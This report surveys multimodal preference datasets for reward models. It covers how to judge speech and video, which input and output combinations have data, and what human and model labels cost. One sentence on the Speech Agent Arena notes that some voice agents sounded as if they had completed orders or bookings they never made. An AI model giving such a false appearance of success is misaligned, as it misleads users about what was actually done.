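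These are the most extreme of 100 prompts, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. They fit the results of Cho and colleagues, in which length mattered more in audio than in text but correctness did not. Text labels may therefore be worth keeping for criteria such as factual accuracy, with new listening tests for length, clarity and tone. *SageLM* (2025) describes a speech judge trained roughly this way. It learns first from many preferences about content, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and then from a small set about how the voice sounds.

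### Limits of the test

The responses were written to be read. *Ready to Speak* (2026) lists symbols, abbreviations and raw web addresses among the features that make written text hard to speak well. The comparison therefore measures what happens when developers convert existing text data to speech, and the results could differ for answers written to be spoken.

Cho and colleagues asked models for responses that suited speech to varying degrees, and annotators chose the better response in each of 20,000 pairs by listening alone. For *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in a formal style, rewrote them with fillers and sentence fragments, and synthesised both versions with the same voice settings. This prevents sound quality from deciding which version wins, but they assumed that the conversational version was better when they labelled the pairs.

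The speech was also synthetic, and mostly in one neutral voice. Broukhim and colleagues tried three other voices on 30 of the prompts. With the most expressive one, the average gap between the winning and losing answers rose from 29 points to 37, close to the 41 points for text. That rise could be due to chance, but it suggests that a neutral voice makes answers seem more alike. None of the recordings fully captured the emotion and hesitation of real speech.

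Finally, 94 people in one country judged 100 harmless prompts. The sample contains no refusals or dangerous requests, so the results don't show how to convert safety data to speech.

### Using AI ratings to find ambiguous pairs

Broukhim and colleagues also collected ten AI ratings for each prompt and modality from each of three model families. When an AI model gave two responses very different scores, people agreed with one another more. The correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.40, but appeared for all three families in both modalities.

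They then checked how well the gap between GPT-4o's scores predicts whether one human rating is enough. Among the 20% of prompts with the widest gaps, a single rater picked the same winner as the panel 76% of the time in audio and 78% in text. Among the 20% with the narrowest gaps, the figures were 52% and 49%. They propose using two raters for prompts with a wide gap (more than 9 points in audio or 23 in text) and three for the rest.

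This cuts the work by a third on the prompts it affects. Only a fifth of the prompts qualify, so the saving on the whole set is about 7%. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same prompts they tested them on, so the saving may be smaller on new data.

The narrow gaps may be more useful than the wide ones. A single label on a pair with a narrow gap is nearly worthless, so a developer can have more raters label it or allow a tie. Even if the extra raters only confirm that the two responses are equally good, that is better than training on a random winner.

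### SpeechCritic: a protocol designed for listening

Conversion also leaves out everything that a voice adds, since the original raters judged only words. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol that keeps the words fixed and varies the delivery. Raters hear a line in English, then two spoken versions of the same Japanese or Spanish translation. They are told not to judge the translation itself.

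The rater first picks the better version overall, with no option to tie. The rater then compares the two versions, with ties allowed, on each of five criteria: similarity to the original speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and accent, and audio faults. Three people judge each pair. In the invented example below, version A keeps the urgency of the English line but has a foreign accent, while version B sounds native but calm.

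| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | A | A | B | A, by two to one |
| Speaker | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Emotion | A | A | A | A |
| Timing | tie | A | tie | tie |
| Pronunciation and accent | B | tie | B | B |
| Audio faults | tie | tie | tie | tie |

Forcing an overall choice gives every pair a winner, which standard training needs. Raters can call a tie on any of the five comparisons, so someone who hears no difference in accent doesn't have to invent one. On the Japanese test set, the majority verdict was a tie for 88% of pairs on audio faults but only 25% on emotion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelling without help, called far fewer ties than people did, so a dataset that relied on its labels would contain many differences that listeners can't hear.

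The five answers also predict most of the overall choices. Huo and colleagues predicted the overall winner by subtracting B's votes from A's across all five dimensions, weighted equally. In the example, A leads by four votes to two. The prediction was right for 93% of Japanese pairs and 83% of Spanish ones.

The vote count shows how much to trust each overall label:

| Language | Unanimous | Two to one | Share unanimous |
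|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 340 | 238 | 59% |
| Spanish | 275 | 309 | 47% |

Three raters choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. The counts imply that two raters agree on 73% of Japanese pairs and 65% of Spanish pairs, compared with the 59% that Ji and colleagues reported for generated sound without written feedback. The tasks differ too much to attribute the higher agreement to the protocol.

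Huo and colleagues trained a judge for Japanese that matched 82% of labels on pairs where raters strongly agreed and 52% on pairs where they were split. The judge may be missing subtle differences, or the split labels may contain little to learn. A developer could give split pairs less weight in training or collect more votes on them. Dropping them would remove the hard examples, as in Omni-Preference.

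## Which input and output combinations have data

Eight of the 15 input sets include text, so 120 of the 225 possible input and output combinations have text in the input. Align-Anything-200K has pairs for eight combinations, which is 3.6% of all combinations and 6.7% of those with text in the input.

These percentages make coverage look worse than it is. Many combinations have no obvious use, such as replying to a picture, an audio recording and a video clip with a picture and a sound. Others barely differ from a simpler combination. A spoken request for a picture (A2I) becomes ordinary T2I once a speech recogniser has transcribed it. The total also depends on how modalities are counted. The *Modality Maturity Index*, a set of 893 test requests from Meta, counts a video with a soundtrack as video alone, which would merge T2AV with T2V.

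That benchmark was designed to cover many combinations of modalities, including documents. But of the 60 combinations that use only text, image, audio and video and have a single output, it has prompts for only 31. Some of the missing combinations are useful. For example, most tests of video understanding combine text with a video and ask only for a written answer, but none of the benchmark's prompts do this.

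A fairer measure counts only the 16 combinations that take text, alone or with one other modality, as input and produce a single modality as output. Align-Anything-200K covers seven of these. Its eighth task, TI2TI, is not among the 16 because it outputs both text and images. Including the later collections and single-task datasets brings the total to 11.

### Datasets built for one task

Image editing (TI2I) now has more preference pairs than most other tasks. *EditHF-1M* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.1 million pairs, all derived from rankings. Three annotators ranked each group of about 23 edits of the same picture on three criteria, which gives roughly 400,000 rankings across 44,300 groups. Each ranking of 23 edits converts into 253 pairs. An earlier set, *EditReward* (2025), has 200,000 manually annotated preferences. The newest, *CropReward* (2026), covers only cropping.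 Its 106,995 pairs come from 15 versions of each image, which implies 1,019 images.

Image-to-video data (TI2V) is harder to build than text-to-video data because the clip has to fit both the prompt and the starting picture. *Aligning Anime Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) got matching prompts and pictures from 5,000 real clips. A model described each clip to provide the prompt, and the clip's third frame became the starting picture. Five generators then produced 25,000 new clips, and six annotators rated all 30,000. *Reg-DPO* (2025) has 4,932 manually annotated pairs showing human activity. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 64,390 pairs for generators that start from text or from a first image. Five professional annotators labelled 30,000 of them. Another 17,000 were labelled by rule, with real clips preferred to generated ones, or clips made in many steps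 preferred to blurry ones made in four or fewer.

The large datasets for speech-to-speech dialogue rely on automatic labels. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) built more than 150,000 pairs from recorded conversations and used AI models to label them. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added 165,700 pairs based on telephone calls. Lu and colleagues have 13,356 pairs, labeled by how they made the recordings. In 10,856 of these, a recording of real people talking is labeled as better than a synthetic version of the same dialogue.

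People compare spoken replies mainly for leaderboards. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat platform where users occasionally hear two replies during their own conversations and vote for one. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants hold a live conversation with each of two hidden models. Both publish rankings, but Artificial Analysis keeps most of its scenarios private. The arena's results suggest that votes alone would make risky training data. The model people liked best completed 74.6% of its tasks, while the most reliable one completed 94.7%. Some calls sounded successful even though the model had never placed the order or made the booking.

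A combination can have plenty of data on quality but none on safety. SafeSora, by Dai and colleagues, provides safety data for text-to-video. Annotators choose the more helpful video and, separately, the less harmful one, so they don't have to weigh helpfulness against harm. According to the project page by PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group behind the dataset, 49% of the prompts could lead to harmful videos, and annotators marked 24% of the videos with at least one of 12 kinds of harm. Models trained on these labels matched people's choices in 72% of harm comparisons and 65% of helpfulness comparisons. The other two safety datasets that An and colleagues list cover text and images, so none of the three covers sound.

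### Coverage by collection

In the table, H means that people chose the labels, M means that models, automatic scores or rules chose them, and H+M means that a collection uses both. A dash means no data. The first 16 rows are the combinations with one output, and the last three are examples with two.

| Combination | Align-Anything-200K | MM-RLHF | Omni-RewardBench (test set) | Omni-RewardData | Omni-Preference | Examples of other datasets |
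|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | H+M | – | H | H+M | – | HelpSteer3 (H) |
| TI2T | H+M | H | H | M | M | RLHF-V (H) |
| TV2T | H+M | H | H | – | M | LLaVA-Hound (M) |
| TA2T | H+M | – | H | – | M | – |
| T2I | H+M | – | H | H+M | – | Pick-a-Pic (H) |
| TI2I | – | – | H | – | – | Xu and colleagues (H), *EditReward* (H) |
| TV2I | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TA2I | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| T2V | H+M | – | H | H+M | – | Dai and colleagues (H) |
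| TI2V | – | – | – | – | – | *Reg-DPO* (H), Cheng and colleagues (H+M) |
| TV2V | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TA2V | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| T2A | H+M | – | H | – | – | BATON (H), Audio-Alpaca (M) |
| TI2A | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TV2A | – | – | – | – | – | V2A-DPO (mostly M) |
| TA2A | – | – | – | – | – | Wu and colleagues (M), SpeechCritic (H) |
| TI2TI | H+M | – | – | – | – | InterMT (H) |
| T2AV | – | – | – | – | – | VAPref-10K (H) |
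| T2TV | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Two of the codes are approximate, because prompts for speech dialogue and for adding sound to video often contain no written text. SpeechCritic's pairs are dubbed lines rather than replies in a conversation. An empty row means none of these collections covers the combination, but smaller or private datasets may exist.

All four single-output combinations of text and images have human labels. For T2I, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of human votes, covering images from more than 100 generators. Five of the 16 rows are empty, and all five involve audio or video. Audio data is scarce even in the rows that have some. For TA2T, the only entirely human-labeled data in the table is the 357 records in Omni-RewardBench, which are for testing.

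### Why some rows are empty

A row can be empty because it lacks prompts, responses or a judge. The dataset builders don't explain the empty rows, so the causes below are inferences.

T2TV (text to text and video) and TI2A (text and image to audio) probably lack data because there are no responses to compare. The *Modality Maturity Index* includes a T2TV request for a cookie recipe with a list of ingredients and a tutorial video. It tested five models from early 2026 or before through their plain APIs, and none could generate video. GPT-5.4 could return text and images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick could return only text, apart from links to existing media.

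The benchmark scores each response by comparing the modalities it contains with those the request needs. If a request needs text and a video and the model returns only text, everything it returned was wanted (precision 1), but half of what the user needed is missing (recall 0.5). The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, the models averaged between 15.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 34.9 (GPT-5.4), and none returned any audio. Precision was above 99% for every model, so they almost never produced the wrong kind of media. Instead, they left out what the user needed or couldn't accept the input.

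A dataset builder can now obtain more than these results suggest. Newer models include Gemini Omni, which produces video, and many products attach separate generators to a text model. When the researchers gave three models tools for generating images, sound and video, the models delivered 71% of the required outputs. They requested tools on only 189 to 502 of the 893 prompts, so a builder would also need to tell them when to use a tool.

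Openly documented models have improved too. An and colleagues list Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025, as accepting all four modalities and answering in text or speech. It could supply TI2A responses, such as a spoken reading of the instructions on a photographed medicine box. Emu3.5 can produce text, images and video, so it is a candidate for T2TV. Both rows are therefore empty mainly because no suitable model existed when Ji and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Builders could start filling them today.

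Missing prompts are a more likely cause for TV2I, TA2I and TA2V. Builders can find plenty of recordings and clips, but not the requests to go with them, such as "design a cover for this song" or "make a poster for this film clip". The *Modality Maturity Index* has no prompts for these three combinations either. Staff wrote its requests and got its media files from their phones or from an image and video generator, which works for 893 test items but is slow for a training set. It would be faster to start from finished work, such as a song with its real cover, as was done with real anime clips for TI2V. Somebody would still have to write what the user might have asked for.

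Video editing (TV2V) seems to lack a reliable judge. In the tool experiment, Gemini 3 Flash judged the outputs against written criteria, while people judged them without the criteria. In most of the examined cases where the model accepted an output that people rejected, the edit wasn't faithful to the original image or video. The criteria were partly responsible for this disagreement because they had to make sense without the input, which makes it hard to check a requirement like "nothing except the sky has changed", though easy to check one like "the sky is pink". Xu and colleagues avoided the problem for images by having people rank edits, with preservation of the original as one of the three criteria. Doing the same for video would require people to compare each edited clip with its source from beginning to end.

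Pooling explains blanks within a column, but not rows that are entirely empty. Omni-RewardData covers four tasks because its ten sources cover only those four. Some of the missing data was available, however. Audio-Alpaca came out more than a year before Omni-RewardData, and Jin and colleagues used it for their test set. They may have left it out of training to keep training and test data separate, although they used HPDv2 for both.

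### What model developers disclose

Developers may have private data for some of the empty rows. *EditReward*, for instance, attributes part of the recent progress in image editing to private training data. The available accounts of open any-to-any models cover preferences in much less detail than earlier stages of training.

An and colleagues reviewed how developers mix data at each training stage. They found that Ming-Omni's developers report separate proportions for image, audio, video and text data, and that Emu3.5's developers break down their instruction data by task. The review gives no comparable breakdown of preference data for any model. It mentions emerging preference datasets for generated sound and speech, but the datasets named in its table of alignment data cover only text, images and video. The review doesn't show whether a model that speaks and draws had preference training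 for both abilities or only for its written answers, though the original technical reports may contain more detail.

### Whether the gaps matter

Combinations without data would matter less if preferences transferred well between modalities. Two results offer some evidence that they do. Omni-Reward improved on generated sound without training on audio pairs, and Omni-Preference's scores fell only slightly on some tests when one modality was left out of training. The Omni-Preference result covers only written answers, though.

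Results on speech suggest that a judge can learn about wording from text but needs audio examples to learn about voices. On the test by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro told conversational wording from formal wording in 98.8% of pairs. When the words were the same and it had to prefer real human speech to a synthetic voice, it was right only 72.6% of the time. A 7B model trained on such pairs reached 96.6%, though some of its advantage may come from learning to recognise the single system that produced every synthetic voice in the dataset.

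*MTalk-Bench* (2025) also found large differences between human and model judges on multi-turn spoken conversations.

Weak judging isn't limited to combinations without preference data. It also occurs in video generation, which has several human-labelled datasets. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests judges of generated video with 8,000 pairs in which the two clips differ in a single property. In one of its eight tests, the losing clip has its frames in the wrong order. People picked the right clip every time, while the best reward model did so 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Two ordinary clips often differ in sharpness, motion and subject as well as frame order, so a reward model can predict most winners without learning to check the order.

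The *Modality Maturity Index* gives another reason not to measure coverage by the number of pairs. Its model judge matched human judgments on 74.4% of videos, 73.6% of sounds and 70.9% of texts, but only 66.5% of images, even though images have far more preference data than sound or video. The image requests may have been harder, and the judge, a Gemini model, may have been biased toward some of the outputs, since Google models generated most of the media. Still, if judging simply improved with the amount of data, we'd expect higher agreement on images than on sound or video.

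Gaps in the data matter most for faults that belong to one medium, such as frames in the wrong order or an unnatural voice, while whether an answer follows the request is easier to learn from other combinations. Builders can often create the missing comparisons without collecting preferences. *IsoVRBench* reports that a reward model trained on its pairs, which differ in only one respect, beat one trained on a larger human-labelled dataset by 3.8 points on a video benchmark. Combining the two kinds of data improved results further.

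The same method could help with combinations that have no data. For TV2V, a builder could take a clip whose sky was edited successfully and restore the original sky halfway through. For TI2A, one recording could read a medicine label correctly and another could change the dose. Such pairs teach a model to detect a known fault, but not to judge which of two correct edits looks better, so some human comparisons would still be necessary.

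The count of 225 also leaves out comparisons between different kinds of output, which a model needs in order to learn when to draw, speak or write. The 15 output sets form 105 pairs that could be compared for the same request. InterMT comes closest to including such comparisons, because its raters can compare a turn that contains a picture with one that doesn't.

The *Modality Maturity Index* would be a good starting point for collecting more data, since at least two researchers checked which outputs each request needs. A builder could pair a response in the expected form with a text-only one and ask people to choose. The better response won't always be obvious. For example, a clear written recipe may be more useful than a tutorial video in which the dough changes colour.

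## What a reliable label costs in each modality

Builders could fill several of the empty rows today, but the labels cost money. The price depends mostly on how long raters have to watch or listen, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate for any task.

### A cost model

Let k be the number of raters who judge each pair, v the seconds each one spends watching or listening, d the seconds spent reading and deciding, w the hourly pay, g the cost of generating the responses, and q the share of pairs the builder keeps. A usable pair then costs

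$$C = \frac{1}{q}\left[\frac{k\,(v+d)\,w}{3600} + g\right]$$

Generation is inside the brackets because the builder also pays for the responses in discarded pairs.

$19 an hour is a realistic wage for raters in Britain and the United States. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, paid 200 listeners in those countries $10 each to rate synthetic speech, and the median session took 32 minutes. *EgoNormia* (2025) reports almost the same rate, $18.95 an hour, for Americans who watched a video clip and chose between written options.

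Suppose rater time costs $19 an hour, and three raters each play the clip once, then take 60 seconds to read two answers and decide. If the builder keeps every pair and the answers cost nothing, a label for a question about a 10-second sound costs 3 × 70 × 19 / 3600 = $1.11. For a 207-second video, the average length in Omni-Reward's video task, a label costs $4.23. Watching takes up 78% of the rater's time on the video question, while listening takes up 14% on the sound question.

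| Raters | Sound, all pairs kept | Sound, 62% kept | Video, all pairs kept | Video, 62% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.37 | $0.60 | $1.41 | $2.27 |
| 3 | $1.11 | $1.79 | $4.23 | $6.82 |
| 5 | $1.85 | $2.98 | $7.05 | $11.36 |
| 9 | $3.33 | $5.36 | $12.68 | $20.46 |

The 62% is the share that survived Omni-Reward's filters. Using nine raters instead of three triples the price, and in the study of spoken answers it raised the reliability of scores from about 0.59 to 0.81. Keeping only unanimous pairs would multiply the cost of each pair kept by 1.7 for Japanese and 2.1 for Spanish, based on the votes that Huo and colleagues collected on dubbed speech.

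The share of pairs kept also depends on the fault a builder wants to cover. *SLVMEval* (2026) made a test set by deliberately damaging long videos and had five crowdworkers check whether the damage was clear. It kept 79% of the pairs with a replaced background but only 27% of those with an erased object. At the same pay and viewing time, a usable erased-object pair therefore costs about three times as much as a usable replaced-background pair.

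Generating the responses is cheap for some tasks but accounts for most of the total cost for others. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a one-megapixel picture from Gemini 3.1 Flash Image at $0.067, so two pictures add 13 cents to about 95 cents of labour. If a video generator charged $0.40 per second, two eight-second clips would cost $6.40, and three people could judge them for $1.20. Replacing those people with a model would save only about 15% of the total.

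The formula leaves out the cost of training raters. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a captioning project in which training annotators was the largest single cost and the main reason the first release stopped at about 4,000 videos. Fixed costs like this add more per pair when the dataset is small. Spending $10,000 on training adds $10 per pair to a set of 1,000 pairs, but only 10 cents per pair to a set of 100,000.

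### What builders report paying

For InterMT, Chen and colleagues employed 30 full-time workers who had already labelled data for commercial models, and paid them $8.56 to $10.23 an hour. The minimum wage in Beijing was $3.66. The whole team would cost about $43,000 to $52,000 for a month of 21 working days, but InterMT doesn't report how many months the work took. At $9.40 an hour, the video label in the example would cost $2.09 instead of $4.23.

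MM-RLHF doesn't report what its annotators earned. If 50 people worked full-time for the project's two months, they put in about 16,000 hours, or 32 minutes per question. That would cost about $150,000 at InterMT's pay rate and $304,000 at $19 an hour, or $1.25 to $2.53 for each of the 120,000 pairs. The cost would be lower if some of them worked part-time.

According to *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), about 6,394 web users labelled the image dataset Pick-a-Pic, while 57 trained experts labelled the second Human Preference Dataset. For the latter's successor, *HPSv3* (2025) reports 9 to 19 annotators per pair, each of whom first had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly. Nine raters at 60 seconds each would cost $2.85 per pair, though people can probably compare two pictures faster.

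Other projects publish a price per task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) covers text, *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* (2025) covers speech, and *VADB* (2025) covers the aesthetics of video.

| Source | What the payment covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | one labelled pair of texts | $0.10–0.70 |
| *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* | one comparison of two speech recordings | $0.83 ($0.90 in French) |
| *EgoNormia* | watching one clip and choosing an option | $0.40 |
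| *VADB* | scoring one video and commenting on it | 1.5 yuan (about $0.21) |

The model's estimate of 32 cents for one rater to label a text pair falls within the Skywork range. The speech price of 83 cents is higher than the model predicts, since it pays for more than two and a half minutes of work at $19 an hour. The speech annotators were professionals who also assessed production quality and enjoyment, which may explain the difference. For VADB, ten people scored each of 13,000 videos and three more tagged it, which implies a total cost of about 214,500 yuan, or $30,000.

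Two projects with very long videos paid annotators less than full viewing would require. For *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026), people checked pairs of answers about 100-hour video collections for about $4.70 per pair. At $19 an hour, this pays for about 15 minutes, so they presumably checked the passages that the answers cited. Crowdworkers for SLVMEval, whose videos averaged 19 minutes, received about $2,685 in total. If five of them judged each of the 4,239 candidate pairs, they earned about 13 cents per judgment, which pays for only a minute and a half even at $5 an hour.

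The SLVMEval interface kept the answer buttons locked until a worker moved to the damaged part of the video. This saves a lot of effort when the dataset builder has inserted the fault and knows where it is, but with an ordinary pair of generated clips, someone has to find the fault first.

Comparisons also tend to be cheaper than scores. The speech project paid $0.62 to rate one recording, so rating two separately cost $1.24, 1.5 times as much as comparing them. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, estimates that one comparison costs about 60% as much as a full rating of a single sample. However, a comparison alone doesn't record whether both responses were bad.

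### Replacing raters with models

VideoPrefer, an early example from 2024, contains 135,000 preference choices about 54,000 videos. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, Wu, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4V score each video from 1 to 5 for following the prompt and for quality. Paying three people $19 an hour to make the same number of choices would have cost well over $100,000. GPT-4V agreed with human labels 69.65% of the time. The researchers compare this with agreement of about 70% between qualified people in other datasets.

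GPT-4V could take at most ten frames per video, and its accuracy peaked at eight. Current models accept whole recordings, and the price is still low. The next table assumes 500 tokens of text, a 1,000-token reply including reasoning, and 25 tokens per second of audio. Video adds 258 tokens per second. That rate comes from an older Google Cloud price page, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, so it may differ for newer models.

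| Question about | Three raters | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 10-second sound | $1.11 | $0.017 | $0.004 |
| a 207-second video | $4.23 | $0.19 | $0.05 |

These are standard prices from late 2026. Batch processing halves them, so a builder can have Neon judge each pair twice, once in each order, for the amount shown. The Flash prices are introductory and will double in January 2027. Three people cost about 64 times as much as Neon for the sound but only 22 times as much for the video, because the model's input also grows with the length of the clip.

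Cheap labels can be poor value if the judge is often wrong. If its mistakes are random, the number of labels needed for a given amount of evidence is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the judge's accuracy. Based on the earlier estimate from Align-Anything's agreement figures, three unaided raters would choose the better of two generated sounds about 79% of the time. A judge with 61% accuracy, like Gemini 2.0 Flash on Omni-Reward's sound task, would need about seven labels to match one label from the three raters, which is still cheaper at these prices. At 53%, the average for existing judges on that task, it would need more than 90, and the saving disappears. Each extra pair also requires generating two more responses.

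Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because collecting more labels only repeats them. In the SLVMEval tests, GPT-5 saw one frame from the middle of each scene. It detected changed backgrounds 99% of the time, slightly more often than people, but chose the video with the right amount of motion 35% of the time, compared with 96% for people. When judging the order of events, it scored 50% and people scored 87%. A single frame doesn't show motion, so more labels made this way would not help. Sending more frames per scene might help, but each label would cost more.

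A stronger judge isn't always enough either. Islam and Song tested 17 models in 2026. The best was right on 75.4% of pairs, while people agreed with the intended answer on 93.0% of a sample. More reasoning and sharper images barely helped, because the models often failed to find the relevant part of the collection.

The most direct test of what human and synthetic labels buy is in text. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced human preference pairs at $1.30 each and synthetic ones at 1 to 2 cents, then trained three models with equal budgets for each kind. Synthetic pairs gave most of their benefit in the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Human pairs overtook them on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and never overtook them on summaries.

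That result favours model labels, but part of the advantage may come from the answers themselves. The synthetic set contains new answers from one model, and training imitates the preferred answers before using the comparisons. Better answers would help during imitation even if the labels were random. Another model also scored the results, although people agreed with it about as often as they agreed with one another.

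Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two kinds of data generally did worse than spending it all on the better kind. But in the VideoPrefer experiments, a reward model trained on both machine and human labels was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% for machine labels alone and 65.8% for human labels alone. That mixture added existing human data to the full set of machine labels. Free public human labels are therefore worth adding, but buying a few new ones just to have a mixture may not be.

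### Paying people only for hard pairs

One compromise is to have a model label everything and send the hardest pairs to people. If Neon screened all the sound questions and three raters judged the hardest 30%, the average cost would fall from $1.11 to about 35 cents. VAPref-10K divides the work similarly, with people labelling the close pairs. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process handled tens of millions more. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

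Sending people only the pairs that a model judge marks as difficult misses the errors the judge makes confidently. If the judge can't detect a click in a recording, it won't mark the pair as difficult, and no person will listen to it. Having three people check a random 5% of the "easy" pairs would show how common such errors are and add about 4 cents per pair, averaged over the whole set. A more cautious version, like the one Broukhim and colleagues propose, has people label every pair and varies only how many people do so, but it saves much less.

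### Getting more from each viewing

For questions about long videos, the cheapest improvement is to ask for more judgments per viewing. Suppose a rater watches the 207-second video once, then takes two minutes to read and rank four answers. Three raters cost $5.18 per video, and ranking four answers gives six pairs, so each pair costs 86 cents instead of $4.23. The six pairs are less useful than six independent ones, because a rater who misunderstands the video may get several wrong.

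Ranking saves less annotator time for generated clips, since annotators have to watch every extra response. It still saves some, because ranking four clips yields six pairs from four viewings, while labeling six separate pairs takes twelve.

Written critiques are also better value when viewing is expensive. If one of the three raters spends another five minutes critiquing both answers, the pair costs $1.58 more. That makes the sound label 2.4 times as expensive, but the video label only 1.4 times. Critiques could then replace some plain labels, as in Align-Anything's experiments with less feedback, though the dataset would cover fewer prompts. Five minutes may be too little for a thorough critique, since annotators in the captioning project spent two to five minutes on each of five aspects of a video, or 15 minutes in all.

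Builders who already pay for several raters per pair can save money by keeping the individual votes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to give a larger score difference to pairs on which four raters agreed more. On a text benchmark, this matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the raters' response times instead, which would require only one rater per pair, didn't help. These experiments don't show the same saving for audio or video, but storing the votes costs almost nothing.

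### How to spend $50,000

The table assumes a developer has $50,000 for generated pictures (T2I), questions about video (TV2T) and generated sound (T2A). Three raters judge each pair, at $19 an hour and 60 seconds to decide. The developer is assumed to keep 80% of pairs, since about a fifth of Omni-Reward's otherwise valid records had conflicting labels. For sound, each rater listens to a pair for 46 seconds, because Ma and colleagues measured an average of 22.8 seconds per clip for music. The video answers come from Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the sounds come from open models at an assumed cost of one cent each.

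| Task | Labour | Responses | Cost per usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I | $0.95 | $0.13 | $1.35 |
| T2A | $1.68 | $0.02 | $2.12 |
| TV2T | $4.23 | $0.23 | $5.57 |

Buying equal numbers would give about 5,500 pairs for each task, with 62% of the money going to video questions. That is a poor division. Pictures already have hundreds of thousands of public human comparisons, and ranking several answers makes the video questions much cheaper. Generated sound has little human data and had the weakest judges in the Omni-Reward tests. A better plan would be:

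| Purpose | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training raters, pilot tests and audits | $5,000 | – |
| T2I, using only new generators | $5,000 | about 3,700 pairs |
| T2A | $25,000 | about 11,800 pairs |
| TV2T, ranking four answers per video | $15,000 | about 2,660 videos and 12,800 pairs |

The text-to-audio portion would be nearly as large as the one announced for Align-Anything-200K, and people would choose every label. The 3,700 image pairs are too few to train a reward model from scratch, but they could update one trained on older public data. At InterMT's pay rates, the same labour budget would pay for about twice as much labelling.

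Spending half the money on human labels for sound is the choice most likely to be wrong, because it relies on judge scores from early 2025. The developer can test this first by spending about $1,060 of the pilot budget on human labels for 500 T2A pairs and having a current model judge the same pairs. If the model matches the human majority about as often as a rater outside that panel does, most of the remaining $25,000 would be better spent on video questions or on an empty row such as TV2V.
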